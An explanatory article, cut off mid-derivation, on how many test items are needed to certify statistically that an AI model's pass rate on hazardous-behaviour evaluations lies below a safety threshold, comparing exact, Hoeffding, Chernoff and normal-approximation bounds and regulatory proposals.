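# Sample sizes needed to certify that a model's benchmark score lies below a safety threshold

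## What it means to certify that a score is below a threshold

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous or harmful behaviour before release. Each test consists of items such as questions about making a pathogen, hacking tasks, or requests that the model should refuse. A grader scores an item 1 if the model solves the hazardous task or gives the harmful answer, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 is called a pass, although it is the unsafe outcome. The safety threshold, τ, is the highest acceptable pass rate.

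Every test has finitely many items, so a model can score below the threshold τ by luck even if its true pass rate is not below τ. Certifying a model means stating that its true pass rate is below τ, with enough evidence to keep the chance of a mistaken certificate under a limit chosen in advance. To calculate how many items this takes, one must first define which pass rate is being certified.

### Which rate

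If a model passes 12 of 100 items, its 12% score describes its performance on those items in that run, and calculating it requires no inference.

Evaluators usually care about the larger population of items that they chose those 100 to represent. The item distribution determines how likely each possible item is to end up in the test. The pass rate, p, is the probability that the model passes an item drawn from that distribution, which equals its expected score. The observed pass rate, 12%, is an estimate of p. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a "super-population."

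NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain if a model answers the same question differently from run to run. Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be selected, so its confidence intervals are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The sampling arguments behind a certificate concern the wider population of questions.

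A pass rate depends on both the model and the distribution of test items. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. On average, a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. If the contract promises 90%, the first tester accepts the system and the second rejects it, although both calculated the accuracy correctly. Similarly, adding tasks that no current model can solve to a hacking test lowers the pass rate without making any model safer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that changing the scoring rule, the threat model or the method of eliciting the behaviour can also change a harm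 rate while the model stays the same.

How often the behaviour occurs among real users, called the rate in use, is a separate quantity. Kaur shows that a sample from the test distribution puts no upper limit on this rate unless some assumption links the test to deployment.

### Certification as a one-sided test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write certification as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data are strong enough to reject a default assumption. The default, or null hypothesis, is that the model is at or above the threshold:

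$$H_0: p \ge \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p < \tau$$

Certifying a model means rejecting H₀. The test is one-sided because only low scores count as evidence against H₀. It can err by certifying a model whose pass rate is at or above τ (a false certification) or by failing to certify a model whose pass rate is below τ (a missed certification). The test caps the probability of false certification at a chosen level δ because that error can put an unsafe model into use.

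The null hypothesis is that the model's score is at or above the threshold. A test too small to reject it produces no certificate, so whoever wants the certificate has a reason to collect more data. If the null hypothesis were that the model is safe, a developer could avoid rejecting it by collecting too little data.

### Twelve passes in a hundred

With τ = 20%, the model that passed 12 of 100 items has an observed margin of 8 percentage points. Its true margin, γ = τ − p, is unknown because p is unknown.

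The test asks how often a model exactly at the threshold would do this well by luck. If the items are independent draws, the chance of k or fewer passes in n items is

$$\Pr(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \tau^{i} (1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

A model whose true pass rate is exactly τ = 0.20 would pass k = 12 or fewer of n = 100 items 2.5% of the time. A score of 12 out of 100 is therefore enough to certify that a model is below the threshold at δ = 0.05, but not at δ = 0.01. With 3 passes on 25 items, the observed rate is still 12%, but a model at the threshold would score that low 23% of the time, so the result is not enough to certify the model at either level.

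The null hypothesis covers every pass rate from 20% upwards, but the calculation uses only 20%. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to robot-control systems, explains that this is enough because 20% is the rate in that range most likely to produce a low score. A model with a true pass rate of 25% would score 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. Limiting the chance of wrongly certifying a model at 20% therefore also limits it for models with higher pass rates.

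The exact upper confidence bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the pass rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have probability δ. Any higher pass rate would make such a result less likely. For 12 passes in 100, the bound is 18.7% at δ = 0.05 and 21.6% at δ = 0.01. A model is certified if its bound is below τ. The bound falls below the true pass rate in at most a share δ of tests, and a model whose true pass rate is at or above τ can be certified only in those tests. Cruder methods give looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from its expected value, gives 24.2% at δ = 0.05, which is too high to certify the model.

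Comparing the observed score itself with τ is a much weaker rule, as the chances of certification on a 100-item test show:

| True pass rate | Rule: observed rate under 20% | Rule: upper bound under 20%, δ = 0.05 | Rule: upper bound under 20%, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 98.5% | 69% | 33% |
| 20% | 46% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

A model exactly on the threshold scores below it in almost half of all tests. Yet the naive rule appears in the safety literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of statistical reasoning that accepts a system solely because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below a threshold of 0.25. If the 0.18 stood for 18 passes in 100 items, a model at 0.25 would score that low about 6% of the time, so a test at δ = 0.05 would not certify the system. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a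 paper on evaluating AI systems in closed loops, handles this better. It found no false admissions in 20 components and compared the 95% upper limit on their rate, 13.9%, with a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand.

The top row of the table shows power, the chance that a model whose true pass rate is below τ gets certified. A model with a true pass rate of 12%, 8 points below τ, fails to be certified in 31% of tests at δ = 0.05 and in 67% at δ = 0.01.

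δ is the chance that a model at or above the threshold gets certified, not the chance that a certified model is unsafe. The two can differ greatly. If 900 models are exactly at the 20% threshold and 100 are at 12%, a test with δ = 0.05 certifies about 42 of the 900 and 69 of the 100. About 38% of the certificates are then false, even though the test certified fewer than 5% of the unsafe models. Judging how far to trust a single certificate therefore also requires an estimate of how common unsafe models were before testing.

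### What a failed certification means, and what a comparison means

Failing to certify a model does not show that it is dangerous. To establish danger, an evaluator has to reverse the test and reject the null hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 20%. With 100 items and an error level of 0.05, that requires at least 28 passes, while certification requires at most 13. A result of 14 to 27 passes supports neither claim, so reporting it as either "safe" or "unsafe" is a mistake. What a developer should do in the meantime is a policy question, and most safety-critical industries put the burden of proof on the applicant.

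Bounding one model's pass rate is also usually easier than detecting a difference between two models. Kaur calculates the sample sizes for harm rates around 1%. On a test of 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs. Detecting that a new model has reduced the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes roughly 3,679 prompts per model, because the comparison involves two noisy measurements and a difference of only half a percentage point. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough for the bound but has only 22.6% power for the comparison.

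The two claims also do not imply each other. A new model can be demonstrably better than the last one and still be above τ. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that many AI developers now judge risk relative to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Unlike a fixed threshold, such a baseline can shift, and they warn that the absolute level of risk can then creep up unnoticed.

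### A certificate on the aviation model

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making this kind of test part of regulation. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to show acceptable risk without stating what rate is acceptable or how to verify it. By contrast, aviation limits the failure probability of a safety-critical function such as flight control to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

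In Stage One of the proposal, a competent authority publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability (τ above, δ in Levy and Perl) and the input domain, which is the range of variation in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise within which the system must behave stably. In Stage Two, the developer computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate over that domain, and the system is certified only if the bound does not exceed τ. Stage Two requires no access to the model's internals, so an outside body can repeat it. A material update to the system triggers a new test against the same two parameters.

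Stage Two uses RoMA and its extension gRoMA. RoMA generates random perturbations of one input and, for each, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether those confidences follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set level. gRoMA repeats this over a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

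The proposal's strength is its separation of stages, but its statistics are much weaker at the failure rates it aims for. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone needs about three billion runs without a failure to certify a rate of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer compute the sample size in advance, but they do not do the calculation. For the same rate at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs, even if the measured failure rate is zero. RoMA's fitted curve can produce very small estimates from few samples, but the certificate then depends on the curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there are no data. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact counts on small collision-avoidance networks, which is reassuring for a threshold of 20% but is little evidence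 of accuracy at 10⁻⁹. They also concede that language models under random typing errors often fail the normality check, in which case the formal guarantee no longer holds.

The case study of an automatic emergency brake is a proof of concept. It splits the 10⁻⁹ budget among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs, but reports no sample size or measured failure rate. Its limit is per operational hour, while gRoMA measures failures per perturbed image, and the study doesn't give a way to convert between them.

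### Who chooses τ and δ

Test data can show that a model gives harmful answers to 3% of requests, but they cannot determine τ. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what the harm is, who bears it and what the model is good for. Levy and Perl compare choosing τ to setting a speed limit, which reflects the accident rate a society accepts in exchange for mobility. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards. These thresholds are proxies for risk that don't specify the likelihood or severity of any harm, so it is harder to justify a particular τ.

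Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide, whereas the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the decision to the companies. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the Code also requires measurable risk tiers and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, such as a test that failed to draw out a model's full ability. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must define their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust them when a release is near. This requirement also matters statistically, because a developer who sets τ = 19% after seeing an upper bound of 18.7% will always pass, and δ no longer limits anything.

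The choice of δ is likewise a judgement about the consequences of error. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, have the user supply both the tolerance and the error level to their testing algorithm, and Feng and colleagues do the same. The customary 0.05 is a convention with no particular justification in AI safety. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to needlessly delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse, and the evaluator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the test result has to shift those odds towards safety by a factor of a hundred before release makes sense.

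With a fixed number of items, a stricter δ makes safe models less likely to be certified. In the 100-item test, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the chance of certifying the 12% model from 69% to 33%. For a given model and threshold, reducing both kinds of error together requires testing on more items.

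## How many independent items one fixed model needs

The number of items needed to certify a model depends on the threshold τ, the false certification probability δ and how far below τ the model scores. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) note in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that a guarantee from held-out data depends only on the measured error and the sample size, so a very large model needs no more items than a small one.

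This holds on two conditions. First, the model has to stay fixed. For a text generator, Lamb and colleagues take this to mean that the weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts do not change between certification and deployment. The developer also has to choose the model before seeing the test items. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the test as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples. Second, the items have to be independent draws from the item distribution, which Langford calls the one unverifiable assumption in the theory.

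### Hoeffding's requirement

Suppose a model passes X of n items. Its observed pass rate is q = X/n, and its observed margin below the threshold τ is γ̂ = τ − q. Certifying the model requires n to be large enough that a model at the threshold would be unlikely to produce so large a margin by luck.

The standard argument turns the number of passes into an exponential and applies Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its expected value divided by a. For a model exactly at the threshold and any λ > 0,

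$$\Pr(X \le qn) = \Pr\left(e^{-\lambda X} \ge e^{-\lambda q n}\right) \le e^{\lambda q n}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda X}\right] = \left[e^{\lambda q}\left(1-\tau+\tau e^{-\lambda}\right)\right]^n$$

The last step uses the fact that the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces this step, which is central to nearly every bound of this kind, to Bernstein in 1924.

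Hoeffding's contribution was a simple limit on the term in round brackets. For any score between 0 and 1 with expected value τ, the expected value of $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$ is at most $e^{-\lambda\tau + \lambda^2/8}$. Substituting this gives a bound of $e^{n(-\lambda\hat\gamma + \lambda^2/8)}$, which is smallest at λ = 4γ̂. The result is

$$\Pr(X \le qn) \le e^{-2n\hat\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{which is at most } \delta \text{ when} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\hat\gamma^2}$$

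At δ = 0.05, an observed margin of 10 percentage points needs 150 items and a margin of 5 points needs 600. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. Tightening δ has a much smaller effect because the number of items depends on δ only through a logarithm. At a 5-point margin, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 600 items to 922.

The evaluator has to choose n before testing, because the formula assumes the score is checked only once. Someone who keeps adding items until the margin looks large enough gets several chances at a lucky score.

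### What the Chernoff bound gains at low rates

Hoeffding's limit holds for every threshold because its λ²/8 term assumes the most variation that scores of 0 and 1 can have. That maximum occurs at a pass rate of 50%, which is far above most safety thresholds.

Keeping the exact term and choosing the best λ gives the Chernoff bound:

$$\Pr(X \le qn) \le e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q,\tau)}, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,\tau)}$$

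$$\mathrm{kl}(q,\tau) = q\ln\frac{q}{\tau} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\tau}$$

kl(q, τ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pass/fail distributions with pass rates q and τ. It measures the average evidence per item against a true rate of τ when the observed rate is q, and it is zero when the two rates are equal. Langford gets Hoeffding's bound from Chernoff's by replacing kl(q, τ) with 2(τ − q)², which is never larger.

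For a model that passes 1% of items against a threshold of 5%, kl(0.01, 0.05) is 0.0247, so 122 items are enough. Hoeffding's formula gives 937. The table shows the same comparison for other margins at δ = 0.05.

| Observed margin | Hoeffding, any threshold | Chernoff, τ = 50% | Chernoff, τ = 20% | Chernoff, τ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 149 | 82 | not possible |
| 0.05 | 600 | 599 | 358 | 59 (no passes) |
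| 0.02 | 3,745 | 3,744 | 2,335 | 614 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 14,978 | 9,465 | 2,659 |

At a threshold of 50% the two bounds are almost identical. At 5%, the Chernoff bound saves more than four fifths of the items.

Bernstein's inequality shows where the saving comes from, because the variance of the scores appears in it directly. For a model at the threshold, that variance is σ² = τ(1 − τ), and the requirement is

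$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)\left(2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\hat\gamma\right)}{\hat\gamma^2}$$

Setting σ² to its largest possible value, ¼, and dropping the second term in the brackets gives Hoeffding's formula. Dropping the second term but keeping the true variance gives the Chernoff formula's approximation for small margins, where kl(q, τ) is close to γ̂²/(2τ(1 − τ)). At a 5% threshold the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum.

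For an observed score of 1% against a 5% threshold, Bernstein's inequality gives 228 items, which is between the other two figures. A version in Langford uses the observed rate in place of the variance and gives 246. Neither always improves on Hoeffding's inequality. At a 50% threshold with a 10-point margin, Bernstein's formula requires 170 items and Hoeffding's requires 150, because Bernstein's has an extra term.

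### The exact bound is the one to report

All three formulas overstate the chance of a lucky score. For pass/fail items, a computer can avoid this by calculating the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which Kaur calls the formal instrument for red-team results. In the earlier example of 12 passes in 100 items, the exact bound certified the model against a 20% threshold at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's bound did not, and neither does the Chernoff bound, which is 21.4%.

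In Langford's two-sided example from weather prediction, a classifier makes 38 errors in 100 predictions. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places its true error rate between 26% and 50%, while the exact calculation places it between 30% and 47%. The difference between the two intervals grows as the observed rate approaches zero, where a developer hopes a safety score will be.

Under the exact requirement, an evaluator can certify a rate below 5% at δ = 0.05 if the model passes at most 1 item in 93, 2 in 124, 5 in 208 or 10 in 336. The permitted observed rate rises from 1.1% to 3.0% across these test sizes and approaches 5% only as the test becomes very large. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies trained by reinforcement learning, tabulates minimum sample sizes for a 5% failure threshold at 90% confidence and also finds that the required sample size grows rapidly as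 the observed rate nears the threshold.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a model produces harmful output. It criticizes them because the lower bound is zero, and therefore useless, when no sample is harmful, and because the bounds jump as samples accumulate. The first problem doesn't affect a certificate, which uses only the upper bound, but the jumps do. A model with 1 pass in 100 has an upper bound of 4.7%, which rises to 6.1% if the model passes the next item. Such a large jump from one item is a sign that the test contains little information about so low a rate, and smoothing the bounds would hide that.

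The looser inequalities are still useful because they show how n depends on the margin and on δ. Hoeffding's inequality also covers partial credit, or a score that averages several answers to the same item, where the binomial calculation does not apply. It requires only that the scores be independent and bounded, according to MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*.

### Central-limit intervals on small tests

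Many published evaluations use a simpler error bar. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, which leads to the familiar 95% interval

$$q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors of this type for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept them for benchmarks with thousands of items but argue against them below a few hundred, and note that specialised benchmarks are often much smaller than that. In their plot of results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some CLT intervals extend below 0% or above 100%. Others have zero width, because the formula gives a standard error of zero when a model passes every item or none.

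The paper's main evidence comes from simulation, where the true rate is known. The simulation drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 datasets. With 100 items, 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed scores, also fell short. Intervals from Wilson's formula, which estimates the variance from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one, came close to their nominal coverage, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior.

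The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates from 0 to 1, and it can be larger at the low rates where certification happens. With a threshold of 5%, a test of 100 items and a one-sided CLT bound at δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the threshold whenever the model passes 2 items or fewer. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% does that 11.8% of the time, so the false certification probability is more than twice the intended 5%. At a threshold of 20%, it is 8.0%.

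The CLT bound can also fail on tests with more than a few hundred items. With 1,000 items and a threshold of 0.5%, it falsely certifies a model at the threshold 12.4% of the time. A model at the threshold is expected to pass five items on both this test and the 100-item one, and the normal approximation is poor when that number is small, however many items there are. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the CLT becomes reliable, and the dependence on expected passes is a good reason not to name one.

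Their recommendation needs some adjustment for certification. They prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to Clopper–Pearson, which they call overly conservative because its intervals contain the true rate more often than advertised. That is a fair complaint for error bars on a leaderboard, but a certificate must keep the error probability at the threshold to at most δ, and an interval with the right coverage on average can exceed that limit. For example, with a 5% threshold and δ = 5%, a model that passes 1 item in 87 has a one-sided Wilson bound just under 5%, yet a model at the threshold would pass at most one item 6.4% of the time. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound requires 93 items for the same single pass, six more than Wilson.

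The Bayesian alternative differs even less. With a uniform prior, the upper limit from n items equals the Clopper–Pearson limit from n + 1 items with the same number of passes. The Bayesian method would certify a model that passes 1 of 92 items.

### How many items to plan for

An evaluator can use the requirements so far to judge whether a result is strong enough after scoring the model. But when planning a test, the evaluator does not yet know the observed margin, which will vary around the true one.

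Suppose a developer believes a model's true pass rate is 10% and wants to certify it against τ = 20%. Hoeffding's table gives 150 items for a 10-point margin. With 150 items, that rule certifies the model only if it passes 15 or fewer. A model with a true pass rate of 10% passes 15 on average, so the developer would get the certificate only about 57% of the time.

To have a good chance of certification, the test needs room for bad luck as well as good. Let β be the acceptable probability of a missed certification, so that power is 1 − β. As before, γ is the true margin. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate has to fall $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ below the threshold, and it exceeds the true rate by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2n}$ with probability at most β. The true margin must be wide enough for both allowances:

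$$n \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2}{2\gamma^2}$$

For δ = 0.05 and 80% power, this gives 450 items. The usual normal approximation has the same structure:

$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\delta\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{\gamma^2}$$

A standard normal variable exceeds z_δ = 1.645 with probability 5% and z_β = 0.842 with probability 20%. The required sample size is now 83 items.

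The gap between 450 and 83 comes mostly from the looseness of exponential bounds, and partly from assuming the largest possible standard deviations. Hoeffding's formula is the normal formula with 2.448 in place of 1.645, 1.794 in place of 0.842, and both standard deviations set to their maximum of 0.5. Using the correct z values reduces 450 to 155, and using the actual standard deviations, 0.4 at the threshold and 0.3 at the true rate, reduces 155 to 83. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) attributes the looseness to "missing factors" in the bounds, which were not improved from 1963 until Talagrand supplied some of these factors in 1995. The Chernoff bound, which has the correct variance but the same loose tails, gives about 226.

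The exact binomial calculation supports the normal approximation. The smallest test that meets both targets has 82 items and certifies a model that passes at most 10 of them. It certifies a model with a true score of 20% with probability 4.6%, and one with a true score of 10% with probability 80.6%. A developer who set targets of 5% false certification and 80% power, but ran 450 items and applied Hoeffding's rule, would get a false certification probability near 0.1% and power above 99%.

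Exact calculation also shows that adding items can reduce power, which the formulas hide. Adding one item to the 82-item test reduces its power to 79.5%, because the maximum number of passes is still 10 and the model has one more chance to exceed it. Power falls to 75% at 87 items, then rises to 83% at 88, where the maximum becomes 11. From 94 items upwards it stays above 80%. Checking a few sizes around the approximate answer is therefore worthwhile before paying for the items.

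The table gives planned sizes for other true rates, with τ = 20%, δ = 0.05 and 80% power.

| True pass rate | True margin | Hoeffding planning | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 450 | 83 |
| 12% | 0.08 | 703 | 136 |
| 15% | 0.05 | 1,800 | 368 |
| 18% | 0.02 | 11,246 | 2,408 |

A normal approximation can still be used to plan the sample size, even though CLT intervals were rejected for analyzing the result. If the approximation is slightly off, the test has slightly more or less power than intended, but the false certification probability doesn't change, provided that the evaluator applies the exact bound to the result.

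The main weakness of any such plan is that it relies on a guess at the true rate. If the model in the example passes 12% of items instead of 10%, the 82-item test has only a 60% chance of certifying it. A small pilot on separate items helps, but 30 items cannot estimate a rate near 10% precisely, so it is prudent to plan for a rate somewhat above the estimate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a planning formula of the same form, but for comparing two models. Its example of about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power is therefore not a default sample size for certifying a single model.

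### Why the cost of a small margin remains

The choice of inequality can change the required number of items by a factor of five, but no analysis can remove the 1/γ² dependence at thresholds in the middle of the range.

To see why, consider two models, one at the threshold and one a margin γ below it. A useful test certifies the first with probability at most δ and the second with probability at least 1 − β. It has only the n scores to go on, and if the two models tend to produce similar scores, every rule will often confuse them. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality makes this precise. In the form that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses to find the limits of human preference comparisons, it says that the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least half of e to the power of minus the divergence between the two sets of scores. For independent items the divergence is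 n times that of a single item, so

$$\delta + \beta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(\tau-\gamma,\,\tau)}$$

For a 10% model against a 20% threshold, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.2, any test needs at least 19 items. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ to about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 28. A more direct use of the data-processing inequality, one of the steps in that paper's argument, does better. The inequality says that boiling the scores down to a single verdict, certified or not, cannot increase the divergence between the two models. Hence

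$$n \ge \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(\tau-\gamma,\,\tau)}$$

The minimum is now 52 items. The exact binomial test needs 82, so a better method could save only 30 items at most.

The 1/γ² comes from the divergence in the denominator, kl(τ − γ, τ), which is at most γ²/(τ(1 − τ)), so each item supplies evidence at most proportional to the square of the margin. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the divergence per toss between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2 is at most 2ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) uses the same biased coin to prove that estimating a distribution to within ε, with error probability δ, takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples for any estimator. *A Simple and Combinatorial Approach to Proving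 Chernoff Bounds and Their Generalizations* (Kuszmaul, 2025) proves the Chernoff bound along with lower bounds that match it up to constant factors in the exponent, so the upper bounds cannot improve much either.

These limits apply to a test whose size is fixed in advance; stopping early once the evidence is clear can lower the average number of items. They also contain the factor τ(1 − τ), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the threshold falls. With δ = 0.05 and 80% power, certifying a model whose true rate is half a percentage point below the threshold takes about 61,800 items if the threshold is 50% and about 2,000 if it is 1%.

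## Thresholds close to zero and results with no passes

A model can score at most one percentage point below a 1% threshold, and only by passing no items. Passing no items is the strongest evidence of safety that a test of a given size can produce, so the minimum number of items for a certificate is the number needed when the model passes none.

A model whose true pass rate is exactly τ has probability 1 − τ of not passing an item. If the n items are independent, it passes none of them with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. The certificate requires this probability to be at most δ:

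$$(1-\tau)^n \le \delta, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\tau)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\tau}$$

If the model passes no items, certifying at δ = 0.05 that its score is below the threshold requires 299 items for a threshold of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. At δ = 0.01, it requires 459, 4,603 and 46,050 items.

When the model passes no items, dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the number of items needed by ten. Hoeffding's formula implies a factor of a hundred, and at a threshold of 1% it requires about fifty times as many items as necessary. The Chernoff bound gives the same result as the exact calculation because kl(0, τ) equals −ln(1 − τ).

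### The rule of three

Since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, the 95% upper bound after n items without a pass is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in the medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is accurate even for small samples. At n = 20, it gives 15%, compared with an exact bound of 14%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

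The rule needs exact counts of passes and items, which AI developers often leave out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not establish zero passes unless the developer also gives the number of items and the rounding convention. For example, four passes on a 1,000-item test could be rounded to 0%, but the upper bound would be 0.91% instead of the 0.30% for zero passes.

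The denominators in its audit also count different things. One OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counts tasks, each with 30 attempts, and a Gemini report allows 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so 40 tasks with 30 attempts each count as 40 items, not 1,200. If the model solves none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 3/40 on the share of tasks it can solve within 30 attempts.

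*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several zero-pass bounds gives an overly pessimistic result. Suppose a model passes none of 300 items in each of ten harm categories. The pass rate in each category has an upper bound of 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 1%. Pooling the 3,000 items gives a bound of 0.1% on the average pass rate, but it doesn't certify that the rate in any single category is below 0.1%.

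### Allowing a few passes

The zero-pass rule needs the fewest items, but it rejects many acceptable models. With a 1% threshold and 299 items, a model with a true pass rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing none. In general, a model with pass rate p is certified with probability about δ^(p/τ). To have an 80% chance of certification at δ = 0.05, a model needs a pass rate less than a thirteenth of the threshold.

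Allowing some passes improves the odds but takes more items. When passes are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and a model at the threshold has k or fewer with probability

$$e^{-n\tau}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{(n\tau)^i}{i!}$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives the multiples of 1/τ in the table. The other columns use the exact binomial calculation, and the last two show the power of each rule at τ = 1%.

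| Passes allowed | Items, approximately | τ = 1% | τ = 0.1% | τ = 0.01% | Power if p = τ/2 | Power if p = τ/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/τ | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/τ | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/τ | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8/τ | 773 | 7,752 | 77,535 | 46% | 99% |

If a model's true pass rate is a tenth of the threshold, allowing one pass instead of none raises power from 74% to 92%. Certifying a model at half the threshold requires a much larger test. With a 1% threshold and 80% power, it takes about 1,940 items, with up to 12 passes allowed.

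The evaluator has to fix both the number of items and the number of allowed passes in advance. An evaluator who plans for 299 items and no passes, but extends the test to 473 items after seeing one pass, will certify a model whose true score is at the threshold 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

For the most dangerous behaviours, a developer may want to investigate every pass, even if the rule allows some. If the developer then retrains the model, the earlier items no longer count towards the certificate.

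### How far a zero-pass result should shift belief

Kaur reads the same data in another way. Instead of bounding the pass rate, she asks how much a zero-pass result should change the odds between two particular rates: an unacceptable rate h and an acceptable rate rh, where r is a fraction below 1. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is at each rate:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-h}{1-rh}\right)^n$$

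Multiplying the prior odds that the model is at the unacceptable rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Let f be the evidence factor, the largest ratio that would count as sufficient evidence. (Kaur writes it as τ, but it is not a threshold on the pass rate.) The required number of items is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln f}{\ln\frac{1-h}{1-rh}} \approx \frac{-\ln f}{h(1-r)}$$

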